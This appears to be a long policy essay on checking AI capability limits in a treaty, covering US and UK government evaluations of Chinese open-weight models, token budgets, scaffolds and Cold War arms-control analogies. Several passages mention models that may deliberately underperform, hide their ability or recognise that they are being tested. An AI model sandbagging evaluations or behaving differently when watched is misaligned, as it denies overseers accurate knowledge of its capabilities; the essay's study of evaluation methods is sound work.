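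GPT-5.5 is a valid case of a different kind, because nobody had tested it on those targets before. It had solved all 22 medium and hard challenges in one of Irregular's older test suites at least once, so that suite could no longer show much about its limits. Only a new test on real products revealed what else it could do. Irregular gives no details of how GPT-5.5 found the flaws, and OpenAI, which worked on the evaluation, would welcome the conclusion that its new model was not much more dangerous than earlier ones. Neither the XBOW case nor Fort's first test reliably measures a gap. GPT-5's contest result and the new FreeBSD bugs are good evidence of ability, but there is no earlier score on the same task to compare them with.

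These cases are hard to apply to a 40-hour line. Olympiad problems, puzzles and short hacking challenges take a person minutes or hours, and a gain of 37 or 54 points on them doesn't convert into hours of software work. The same-model comparisons also span five months at most, because people move on to newer models, so they don't measure what the tools of 2028 might get out of a model from 2026. A state could get a rough idea by running an open-weight model from 2024, whose early scores are on record, on the same tasks in today's best scaffolds.

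## Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

The US government has tested several Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. These tests are the closest public cases of a state judging a rival's model whose weights it has. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ran the tests to learn how far Chinese models are behind American ones, not to check compliance with a treaty. It therefore usually reports a gap in months, whereas checking a model against a capability line would require measuring its level of ability.

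### How CAISI runs a test

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest description of the method. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Beijing company. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled instead of using Z.ai's online service, which might have given different results. It chose a version that stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to customers. It also reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks to make sure that neither the lower precision nor an installation mistake had weakened the model.

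For most tasks with many steps, CAISI runs every model in the same ReAct loop with the same token limit. It also had the American models' external safety filters switched off so that refusals would not lower their scores. All the models kept the tendency to refuse that their developers had trained into them. That tendency probably lowered GLM-5.2's scores very little, since the model refused none of ten tasks that involved writing attacks on software.

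### From test scores to months

CAISI combines the benchmarks with item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θ<sub>*i*</sub> and each task *j* has a difficulty δ<sub>*j*</sub>. The chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(θ<sub>*i*</sub> − δ<sub>*j*</sub>)</sup>).

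CAISI reports ability on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a task has a difficulty of 800 points, a model with an ability of 800 solves it half the time. A model at 1,200 has odds of ten to one and solves it 91% of the time, while a model at 400 solves it 9% of the time.

Nobody knows the models' abilities or the tasks' difficulties in advance, so software estimates both by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Two models' ratings can then be compared even if the models took partly different tests.

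CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times V4 Pro's, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI also expresses the gap in months by finding an older American model at the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier.

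The method gives each model a single ability rating, so it assumes a model that is better at mathematics is better at hacking by the same factor. CAISI gives V4 Pro's rating a margin of 28 points either way, which reflects uncertainty in fitting the results it collected. The margin doesn't cover what the model might score with another scaffold or after further training.

### Eight months or two

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. It interpreted DeepSeek's own scores as showing that V4 Pro matched GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives a less favorable estimate, placing the model about three to six months behind the frontier.

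CAISI attributes the difference between the eight-month and two-month estimates to the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, while CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results. CAISI also included two benchmarks that the developers should not have been able to train on: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and a set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles that are not public. The table shows some of the scores.

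| Benchmark | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public set (puzzles) | 46% | no result | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
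| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |

V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 in mathematics but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the first three benchmarks. Its profile is almost the same as that of GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, and both score well on SWE-Bench Verified and poorly on PortBench. PortBench may simply be harder, so that it separates models that look alike on easier tests. V4 Pro's poor score there need not mean that DeepSeek trained it for the public tests.

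CAISI had found a similar profile when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The model scored 93.1% on one set of mathematics problems, ahead of GPT-5's 91.8%. But it scored only 40.0% on a set of hacking challenges called Cybench, against 73.5% for GPT-5 and 49.5% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. A developer and a rival government could each have cited an accurate score that supported their own account of the model.

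CAISI also says, in a footnote to its V4 Pro results, that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget. By CAISI's own account, then, the same weights would probably score higher in someone else's set-up. This applies to every model CAISI tests, including American ones, and CAISI doesn't use it to explain the gap between eight months and two.

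### How hard the testers tried

CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens per attempt on PortBench and the hacking challenges, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. These limits aren't directly comparable to AISI's 50 million tokens because CAISI's are weighted. Each token the model writes counts as 1. Each new token it reads adds 0.23, and every input token, new or old, adds 0.02 each time the model reads it.

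Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens, receives 300,000 tokens of new text, and rereads its notes and files so often that its total input reaches 20 million tokens. CAISI would count 200,000 + 69,000 + 400,000 = 669,000 weighted tokens. A tester who counts everything the model reads and writes would count 20.2 million.

AISI's count seems to be of the second kind. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens with V4 Pro cost $1.19. At the price CAISI lists for new text, that much input would have cost $174, so nearly all of it must have been old text, which DeepSeek bills at less than 1% of the normal price. CAISI's limits therefore allow more tokens than they appear to, but 1 million weighted tokens can cover at most 50 million ordinary ones, because each token read counts as at least 0.02 weighted tokens. The models AISI tested were still improving on short hacking tasks at 50 million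 tokens, so V4 Pro would probably have scored higher than 32% on the hacking challenges with a larger budget.

Raising the token limit does not always change how models compare, though. AISI tested V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. When AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each Chinese model still matched the same American one, so the extra computation evidently helped both sides by similar amounts.

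Prompts can also affect scores. For the mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI used a short prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without the prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower. GLM-5.2 beat V4 Pro by about two points on two of the three mathematics benchmarks, so with a plainer prompt it would probably have lost on all three. Z.ai had published the prompt, but an inspector with a stolen model might not know that it existed.

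None of these assessments reports any fine-tuning, although the weights of K2 Thinking, V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were available for it. CAISI says it did not test versions of GLM-5.2 with the trained refusals removed. AISI says it made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate their capabilities. The underestimate may be slight for a model that its developer has already trained extensively, as OpenAI had with gpt-oss, but Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5 suggests it can be much larger for other models.

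CAISI used its copies of the weights mostly to control how the models ran. Without fine-tuning, it could have got many of the same scores by sending questions to a trustworthy online service.

### GLM-5.2 tested by two governments

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on programming. But CAISI found it clearly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on that test, about the same as V4 Pro. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking, CAISI rated it level with Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

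AISI had found the same match for hacking, using its own tasks and budgets. So two governments can test the same weights separately and agree on where a model ranks. That is encouraging for a treaty, although these two are close allies and both compared the model with a similar set of American models.

The Chinese models compared less favorably on longer tasks. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it came out. AISI can't tell from these runs whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it can't keep a long plan going. The difference matters to a state worried about 40-hour tasks, because a better scaffold might fix the planning problem.

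These tests also go out of date quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and NIST (2026) published CAISI's assessment on July 17. Moonshot had announced a stronger model, Kimi K3, the day before.

### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were out

CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together and published the results within a week, on July 23, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot had promised the weights by July 27, so the testers presumably used a hosted copy. They say the hosting arrangements limited them to some of their hacking tests. They therefore tested an open-weight model under roughly the same conditions as a closed one.

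In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps and the best American models averaged 28.5. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3 was further from finishing a typical attempt than 17 out of 32 suggests. Opus 4.6 got about as far in AISI's April test, so K3 was at about the level of a model five months older.

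K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. This proves that the model can do it, but is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the testers had stopped after five attempts, they would have had an even chance of missing the success and reporting that K3 couldn't complete the attack.

K3's overall hacking score comes from a single benchmark, ExploitBench, in which models try to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most capable American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. If the flaws were 41 independent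 tries of equal difficulty, this result would imply with 95% confidence that K3's success rate for such attacks in this set-up is below about 7%.

Moonshot's own results again looked much better. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, according to the count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). On ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 had scored 38% in CAISI's test earlier that month. The Decoder suggests that K3 may have learned from the outputs of Anthropic's models, whose filters block advanced hacking, and so picked up their general skills but not that one. The scores fit that explanation, but they would also fit if Moonshot had not trained K3 much on hacking.

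Small differences between these reports deserve little weight. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own assessment and 24.4% in the joint one, published six days later. The testers don't explain the change. The difference is more than three times the standard error CAISI reported for the first score, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, and the set-up or the scoring probably changed.

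### The argument over the eight months

Brand and Lambert (2026) published the most detailed criticism of the V4 Pro result in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*. They argue that three benchmarks produce most of the gap: the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI ran only some of the hacking challenges on V4 Pro and estimated the rest of the score statistically. It scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the official leaderboard. It also weighted five subject areas equally, and the hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2 were each the only test V4 Pro took in their area. If CAISI applied these weights only to the nine benchmarks V4 Pro took, the three disputed ones made up half of the total.

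On the science and mathematics questions in the table, all four models score 87% or more, so those tests barely distinguish them. Any method for finding differences between strong models will depend on the tests that some of them still fail. CAISI can be faulted for having few such tests, but giving the easy ones more weight would have made the gap look smaller without adding evidence about it.

Other measures give shorter gaps. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index, on which the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Epoch AI also puts Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The Decoder disputed CAISI's claim that the gap is widening, citing an independent index on which the gap has stayed about the same, and it suspects CAISI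 of a political agenda. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, which limits how far it could steer a result, but it chose the benchmarks and built several of them.

Brand and Lambert's other objection is more relevant to what a model can do at its best. They say that CAISI and Epoch AI both use simple set-ups, while developers train their models to work in products such as Claude Code. A fair comparison, they say, would give every model its preferred scaffold and its own prompts. METR's experiments partly counter this objection, since neither Claude Code nor Codex did measurably better than a plain scaffold, but METR tested American models. In Liu and Han's tests, one of DeepSeek's later models did much better in OpenCode than in a bare command-line scaffold, so CAISI's plain loop could be lowering Chinese models' scores more than American models' scores.

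The estimated gap in months is quite sensitive to the scaffold used. If GPT-5 had the same rating as V4 Pro, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months, or 57 points a month. A scaffold that tripled V4 Pro's odds of success on a typical task would add about 190 points to its rating and shorten the gap by more than three months, provided it did not improve the American models' results.

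Brand thinks open-weight models are closer to the frontier than the tests suggest, while Lambert thinks they are further behind. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) agrees with Lambert, arguing that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but sometimes generalize less well. Clark works at Anthropic, which sells closed models. PortBench and AISI's results on The Last Ones both fit Clark's view, but neither shows whether the weakness would remain after a few weeks of further training.

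### No second look at the same weights

CAISI doesn't seem to have published an assessment of a Chinese model since the joint test, whose page it last updated on August 12, 2026. Moonshot has since released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) calls the largest open-source model in the world. K3.1 Pro did much better than K3 on hacking tests, so the July result is already a poor guide to what Moonshot's models can do.

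CAISI may have unreleased results. A former State Department official writes in Just Security (2026) that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of the model's release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months while its leaders hesitated.

CAISI also does not seem to have retested any of these models with better tools. V4 Pro appears in the July assessment of GLM-5.2, but nearly all its scores are the May scores with an extra decimal place, so CAISI evidently reused them. CAISI could do a real retest cheaply by running the April weights in a scaffold from December and fine-tuning them for a few weeks. The rise in the score would directly measure how much the first test had missed.

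The closest thing to a retest comes from outside government. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the April and August versions of V4 Pro. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but did not control it. The August version remained below the best open-weight and closed models in all five risk areas examined. Because the two versions are different models, the comparison measures DeepSeek's progress, not improvements in testing. Concordia AI also tested only through an online service. On some well-known safety tests, it often saw signs that the model recognized the test, and it advises caution with those results.

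The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. CAISI did not design its capability tests to detect a model that deliberately underperforms.

### Using an old American model as a yardstick

CAISI's tests are good evidence that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5 when both worked under the same modest conditions. They don't establish either model's maximum capability or give a time horizon, so a state couldn't use them alone to decide whether V4 Pro was below a 40-hour threshold.

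The match with GPT-5 could still help in estimating how much V4 Pro might improve. Engineers have worked with GPT-5 since August 2025, and OpenAI knows how it responds to further training. If everything people have tried since its release had raised GPT-5's time horizon by 60%, that would be a sensible first guess for V4 Pro too. The guess could be wrong, because two models that score alike in one scaffold can respond quite differently to another, as the web-research results on the MIT team's leaderboard showed. If OpenAI agreed to help, CAISI could improve the guess by giving both models the same new scaffold and the same extra training, then checking whether they still scored alike.

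## Arms treaties and weapons that could be upgraded

During the Cold War, American analysts could photograph and measure Soviet weapons, but a weapon's capabilities also depended on how the Soviets might later modify or use it. This problem arose with two treaties of the 1970s. One limited defenses against nuclear missiles, and the United States feared that the Soviets could turn anti-aircraft missiles into such defenses. The other limited long-range bombers, and the two governments argued for years over whether a new Soviet plane counted as a long-range bomber.

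### Anti-aircraft missiles that might stop a nuclear attack

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in May 1972. Both expected that if either side built a nationwide defense, the other would build enough extra missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty therefore limited each country to two small defended areas, with at most 100 interceptors (missiles that destroy other missiles in flight) at each. In 1974, the two countries cut the limit to one area each.

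The treaty did not limit defenses against aircraft. But if the Soviets could upgrade their anti-aircraft missiles to hit nuclear warheads, they might get the nationwide defense the treaty banned. American agencies had already disagreed about one of these missiles, the SA-5, in the 1960s. According to The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy*, military officials were far more alarmed about it than the CIA.

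Article VI of the treaty dealt with upgrades. Each side promised not to give its non-ABM missiles, launchers and radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles", and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The other side might observe such a test, but it could only estimate what the equipment was able to do. Under Article II (text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library), an interceptor "of a type tested in an ABM mode" counted as an ABM interceptor, so a forbidden test could bring every missile of that type under the treaty's limits.

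The treaty didn't define a test in an ABM mode. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* (2000) explains that the United States published its own definition when it signed. Under that definition, an interceptor would break the rule if it flew against a target with a flight path like a strategic missile's, in conjunction with a test of ABM equipment at the same range, or higher than it needed to hit aircraft. The two sides agreed on a definition in 1978 but kept it secret.

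The Pentagon also had a simpler rule, which its research director, John Foster, had described to the Senate in 1972. Targets in anti-aircraft tests should fly no faster than 2 kilometers per second, and interceptors should hit them no higher than 40 kilometers. If a test exceeded either limit, the Pentagon reviewed it more closely using the secret definition, but didn't treat the excess itself as a violation.

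### The 1997 agreements

By the 1990s, the defenses that might be upgraded were American. After Iraq fired dozens of short-range missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted better defenses against short- and medium-range missiles, known as theater missiles. Russia feared that these defenses could also stop its strategic missiles.

The old treaty was little help because it didn't define a strategic missile either. In 1972 the parties counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of 1,400 kilometers as strategic. By the 1990s both countries had retired their older, shorter-range submarine missiles, while China had a theater missile that could fly 3,500 kilometers. By the 1972 standard, a defense against the Chinese missile could count as a banned ABM system even if it could do little against a modern strategic missile.

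The Americans proposed counting an interceptor as an ABM interceptor only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target flying faster than 5 kilometers per second. The Chinese missile reached about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. Russia objected that an interceptor might stop a strategic missile even if nobody had tested it against one. A wary tester could make the same objection to the 25-hour result in the opening example.

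Russia wanted limits on the missile defenses themselves, including a top speed of 3 kilometers per second for interceptors and restrictions on how many each side could deploy and where. The United States refused. Its most advanced Army system flew at about 2.8 kilometers per second, but the Navy was considering interceptors that flew faster than 4.

After almost four years of talks, the United States, Russia and three other former Soviet states signed two agreements in September 1997 that treated slower and faster interceptors differently.

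| | Interceptors up to 3 km per second | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest target allowed in tests | 5 km per second | 5 km per second |
| Longest range of target allowed in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
| Interceptors based in space | Always counted as faster | Banned |
| Who decides whether a system complies | Nobody, if its tests stay within these limits | Each country, for its own systems |

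The interceptor speed was only a dividing line, so the United States could still build faster interceptors. In a March 1997 joint statement, printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), the two presidents declared that neither side had plans for land- or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometers per second, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5. Either country could change its plans at any time. The parties also agreed to exchange information about their systems every year and to announce tests in advance.

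The agreement gave Russia the least protection against the faster interceptors, the ones that worried it most. The parties promised that their theater defenses would not pose a "realistic threat" to each other's strategic forces, but they set no limit on the number of interceptors or the power of radars. Some Russian observers thought the agreement required both countries to approve a new system before the United States could deploy it, but the Clinton administration denied that Russia had any veto.

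The agreements could take effect only together with a further agreement about which states would replace the Soviet Union in the treaty, according to a fact sheet from the Federation of American Scientists (1997). President Clinton promised to submit them all to the Senate once Russia's parliament had approved a separate treaty on nuclear weapons. The parliament did so in April 2000, but at the end of that month the administration still hadn't said when it would submit them. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty itself on June 13, 2002 (Common Dreams, *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, 2024), so there was no longer a treaty for the agreements to clarify.

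By then the ban on tests had become a problem for the Americans. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* notes that Article VI prohibited them from using other radars in interceptor tests. A ban on tests can therefore restrict a country that takes it seriously, even when a limit on capability is too vague to apply.

### How far the Backfire could fly

The Soviet Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called the Backfire, was well suited to attacking Europe and American ships. If it could also reach the United States, it arguably should have counted as a heavy bomber under the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II). In 1974 the two countries had agreed on a limit of 2,400 long-range missiles and bombers each, so counting the Backfire would have forced the Soviets to give up other weapons.

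Analysts measured the plane from American satellite photographs, which showed details smaller than 30 centimeters. They estimated how much fuel would fit inside and made assumptions about its engines and how its crew would fly it. Early estimates assumed that fuel filled most of the available space and that the engines were improved versions of those on a Soviet supersonic airliner. In 1976 the CIA used new intelligence to revise these assumptions and cut its range estimate by about 2,200 kilometers.

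That year the CIA and the State Department put the range at roughly 6,500 to 7,700 kilometers, and the Air Force put it at 10,000. An intelligence officer who reviewed the dispute wrote that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts".

The Soviets claimed a much lower figure of 2,200 to 2,400 kilometers, according to Kissinger's *Message From Secretary of State Kissinger to the President’s Assistant*. They may have meant the plane's radius, which is how far it can fly and still return, in which case its total range would have been about twice that.

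The Backfire's range depended heavily on how high and how fast it flew. It could fly farthest at high altitude and below the speed of sound, and the Air Force based its case partly on flights of this kind. But the plane seemed designed for supersonic dashes and low flights through heavily defended areas, which use much more fuel. *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* (Croker, 1980) describes contractors' studies in which the plane could just about attack the United States without refueling if the crew flew high, made a one-way trip and landed in a neutral country.

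Refueling in the air would have removed most of the doubt about the Backfire bomber's range. Every Backfire that analysts had seen by 1976 had a refueling probe, so the Air Force argued that the Soviets meant it to fly long distances. But the Soviets had few tanker planes and weren't building up the fleet. The Defense Department also thought the Soviets could extend the bomber's range fairly quickly by adding fuel tanks, or with more work by improving the engines or lengthening the body.

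Most of the agencies agreed that the Soviets were using the Backfire mainly against nearby land targets and ships. The CIA thought the Soviets would almost certainly upgrade the plane or build tankers before giving many Backfires missions against the United States. The Defense Intelligence Agency answered that the Soviets could use whatever long-range ability the plane already had whenever they chose. More accurate measurements couldn't have settled this part of the dispute, because it concerned what the Soviets would do with the plane.

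The Space Review says the actual range was about 6,800 kilometers, close to the CIA's lower figure. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Tu-22M BACKFIRE (TUPOLEV)* gives that as the range of an improved later version. The plane that the agencies argued about in 1976 probably couldn't fly that far.

The Air Force's error may have been partly deliberate. An engineer at McDonnell Douglas, which analyzed the plane for the CIA, later told the journalist Bill Sweetman that the head of Air Force intelligence had threatened the company's fighter-jet contract unless it changed its numbers. The company refused. This is only one engineer's account, but it suggests that an agency's estimate of a rival can serve the agency's own interests.

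### The assurances of 1979

The United States eventually agreed not to count the Backfire as a heavy bomber and asked for promises about it instead. On June 16, 1979, at the Vienna summit, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement, which appears in full in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Brezhnev called the Backfire a medium-range bomber and said the Soviets would not extend its radius enough to strike the United States, did not intend to give it that ability by refueling it in the air, and would not build it any faster.

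The statement didn't give the current production rate. Carter asked for confirmation that it was 30 planes a year, but the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, refused to answer. After another day of argument, Brezhnev confirmed the number.

The promise about upgrades stayed vague. Carter said that any significant increase in the plane's range or payload would break it, and the Soviets replied that American interpretations didn't bind them. According to Croker, a draft report by the Senate Armed Services Committee called the Soviet statement false because the Soviets were promising not to give the plane an ability that the United States knew it already had. Congressional committees also disagreed about whether the United States would detect an upgrade. A House panel thought the Soviets could make significant improvements undetected, while the Senate Foreign Relations Committee thought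 the United States would probably detect a large-scale effort.

The promise about production was much easier to check. American photo analysts later calculated that the Soviets had built Backfires at a rate of 30.5 a year between July 1982 and July 1983. That was almost exactly the promised rate, even though the Senate never voted on SALT II.

### What the negotiators limited instead

In both disputes, the negotiators came closest to a workable rule when they based it on something the other side could observe instead of on capability. For missile defenses, they used the speed and range of the targets in tests. For the Backfire, they used the number of planes built each year, and American officials also expected to detect any attempt to pair the bombers with tankers.

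Other parts of SALT II worked the same way. If one side flight-tested a cruise missile beyond 600 kilometers, every missile of that type counted as having that range. To take a converted bomber off the list, a country had to show "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features that indicated whether the plane could still do a heavy bomber's job. The parties also agreed not to encrypt the radio data from test flights if that would impede verification.

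None of these rules firmly limited what a weapon could do. As Russia had pointed out, an interceptor might work against a target that nobody had tried it on. But a government would be reluctant to rely for its survival on a defense it had never tested against a realistic target, so the ban on tests made any hidden ability less useful.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A state that holds a copy of its rival's model can run the model as often as it likes. The analysts who studied the Backfire bomber lacked that advantage and had to work from photographs and other intelligence.

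But the analysts could use physics to limit their estimates of the Backfire's range, because a plane's fuel load limits how far it can fly without refueling. Sweetman and a colleague estimated from a grainy magazine photograph that the Backfire carried 50 tons of fuel, and a Soviet fact sheet later gave the figure as 54. Even exact measurements of a weight file don't give testers a similar upper limit on the model's capabilities.

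Upgrades are also much cheaper and faster in software. To make the Backfire bomber a dependable threat to the United States, the Soviets would have had to modify planes one by one or build a fleet of tankers, probably over several years and in view of satellites. A rival that develops a better scaffold or fine-tunes the weights successfully can copy the improvement to every data center it owns within hours.

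The rival can also test the improved model in secret. A missile test needs a range, a target and a flight that radars and satellites can follow, while an AI test can run on the same chips as ordinary work and may look no different from outside. A treaty banning tests on 40-hour tasks would therefore be very hard to enforce. Secret tests would also make the hidden ability more useful, because the rival could run the model thousands of times and learn how reliable it was before using it. The closest AI equivalent of the tanker fleet is probably a large stock of chips, which is hard to hide but would reveal only upgrades that need a lot of computation.

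## Ways to write a capability limit that can be checked

Cold War negotiators did best when they limited something the other side could observe. Two states that want to limit AI models could try to do the same by writing a test into their treaty. Suppose they agree that no model may have a time horizon above 8 hours on cyberattack tasks at an 80% success rate, but don't specify how many tokens it may use. On AISI's July 2026 estimates, the best models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task, well within the limit, but about 14 hours with 50 million tokens, which exceeds it. The two states could therefore test the same weights on the same tasks and report their results honestly, but disagree about whether the model complies because they used different token budgets.

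### The price of a safety margin

The simplest fix is to keep the test at 2.5 million tokens and lower the limit. The larger budget lengthened the horizon sevenfold, so the parties could divide 8 hours by seven and ban any model that scores above about 69 minutes on the smaller budget. The ban would then correctly cover the 2-hour models.

The sevenfold margin equals about 2.8 doublings of the time horizon (7 ≈ 2<sup>2.8</sup>). In February 2026 AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months, so the margin equals about 13 months of progress. Without it, developers could have kept improving their models for about nine months, until the best ones scored 8 hours on the cheap test. The margin would instead require them to stop immediately and give up models from roughly the last four months.

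The loss in months depends on how fast models are improving. The last two rows of the table use doubling times from The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. In its own post, AISI says only that the trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

| Doubling time | Basis | Sevenfold margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI's November 2025 estimate | 22 months |
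| 4.7 months | AISI's February 2026 estimate | 13 months |
| 67 to 91 days | Recent trend at 2.5 million tokens | 6 to 8 months |
| 40 to 50 days | Recent trend at 50 million tokens | 4 to 5 months |

A government that expected to give up a year of progress might therefore give up only half of that. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so one unusual model doesn't explain the spread.

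With this margin, the treaty would also ban some models that comply with the real limit. If a model scored 90 minutes on the test with the smaller token budget and gained only fourfold from the larger one, its horizon would be 6 hours, but the treaty would still forbid it. Older models tend to gain less from extra tokens, so they would be the most likely to be wrongly banned.

Open-weight models would be close to the limit. AISI found that the leading ones were four to five months behind the frontier on short hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. At 4.7 months per doubling, they would score about an hour on the cheap test, just within the limit. The next ones might exceed it, and countries could not use a treaty to withdraw a model that a company had already published.

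If the parties wanted a stricter treaty that held models to 2 hours with any budget, the same margin would lower the limit on the low-budget test to 17 minutes. AISI estimated a horizon of 16 minutes for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, so the treaty would forbid most of the leading models released since then, including some that anyone can download.

However, the margin accounts only for error from the token budget, and not all of that, because some models were still improving at 100 million tokens. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 65 minutes on the test with a small token budget and 7.6 hours with 50 million tokens. If a better scaffold or a few weeks of fine-tuning adds another 60%, its horizon is about 12 hours. The margin also offers little protection against a model trained to hide its ability.

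The right margin would also change over time. If horizons double every 4.7 months with the small budget and grow 60% faster with the large one, a sevenfold gap between them becomes about twentyfold after a year. The parties would then have to lower the limit on the small-budget test from 69 minutes to 24 to keep the same 8-hour limit with the large budget.

A dispute over a result near 8 hours would also depend on very few tasks, since AISI had only six of that length or longer in May. The parties to a treaty could fix this with fairly little effort. Having three experts complete each of 100 eight-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, or a little over a year of one person's work.

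### A fixed test

The parties could raise the token budget and specify the rest of the test instead of relying on a large margin. They would have to agree on the tasks, the scaffold, the number of attempts and whether the model is told when an answer is wrong. They would also have to agree on how to count tokens, since CAISI's limit of 1 million weighted tokens can allow up to 50 million ordinary ones.

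Two hostile governments could each reproduce the result of a fixed test. AISI keeps its token cap fixed for a similar reason. The British and American governments agreed on where GLM-5.2 ranked in hacking even though each used its own tests, so agreement should be easier with a shared test.

But a rival would design its models around the test, for example by training them to work best in a private scaffold. They would then score low in the agreed scaffold, even though the rival had broken no rules. McFadyen and colleagues warn that comparable results don't necessarily show everything a model can do. They used simple methods that work on many benchmarks to establish a minimum that other testers could reproduce.

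They recommend measuring a model over a wide range of token budgets, which would make the test harder to game. The treaty could say that a model passes only if its horizon stops rising before it reaches 8 hours. In the example, a tester who measured a 2-hour horizon with 2.5 million tokens would have to keep increasing the budget and would find the 14-hour horizon. AISI is developing a similar rule, the "minimum informative budget", for checking whether a model has stopped reaching harder tasks.

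A horizon can also stop rising because of the test's rules. If the software ends every attempt after 100 steps, extra tokens can't help a model that needs 200 steps. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each model response and reran any attempt that hit this limit. A treaty would need similar rules, but it would still miss gains from a scaffold left out of the test.

### Testing stored weights again

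The parties could keep a sealed copy of every approved model and retest it as methods improve. This is the most direct protection against tools that don't exist yet. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch leaderboards, research papers and public code for new techniques, and reassess their released models whenever one appears. Treaty inspectors could do the same.

To show that nobody had altered the stored copy, the parties would record its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing even one weight would change the code. Harack and colleagues describe a registry that would store each model's fingerprint with its test results and the computation used to train it.

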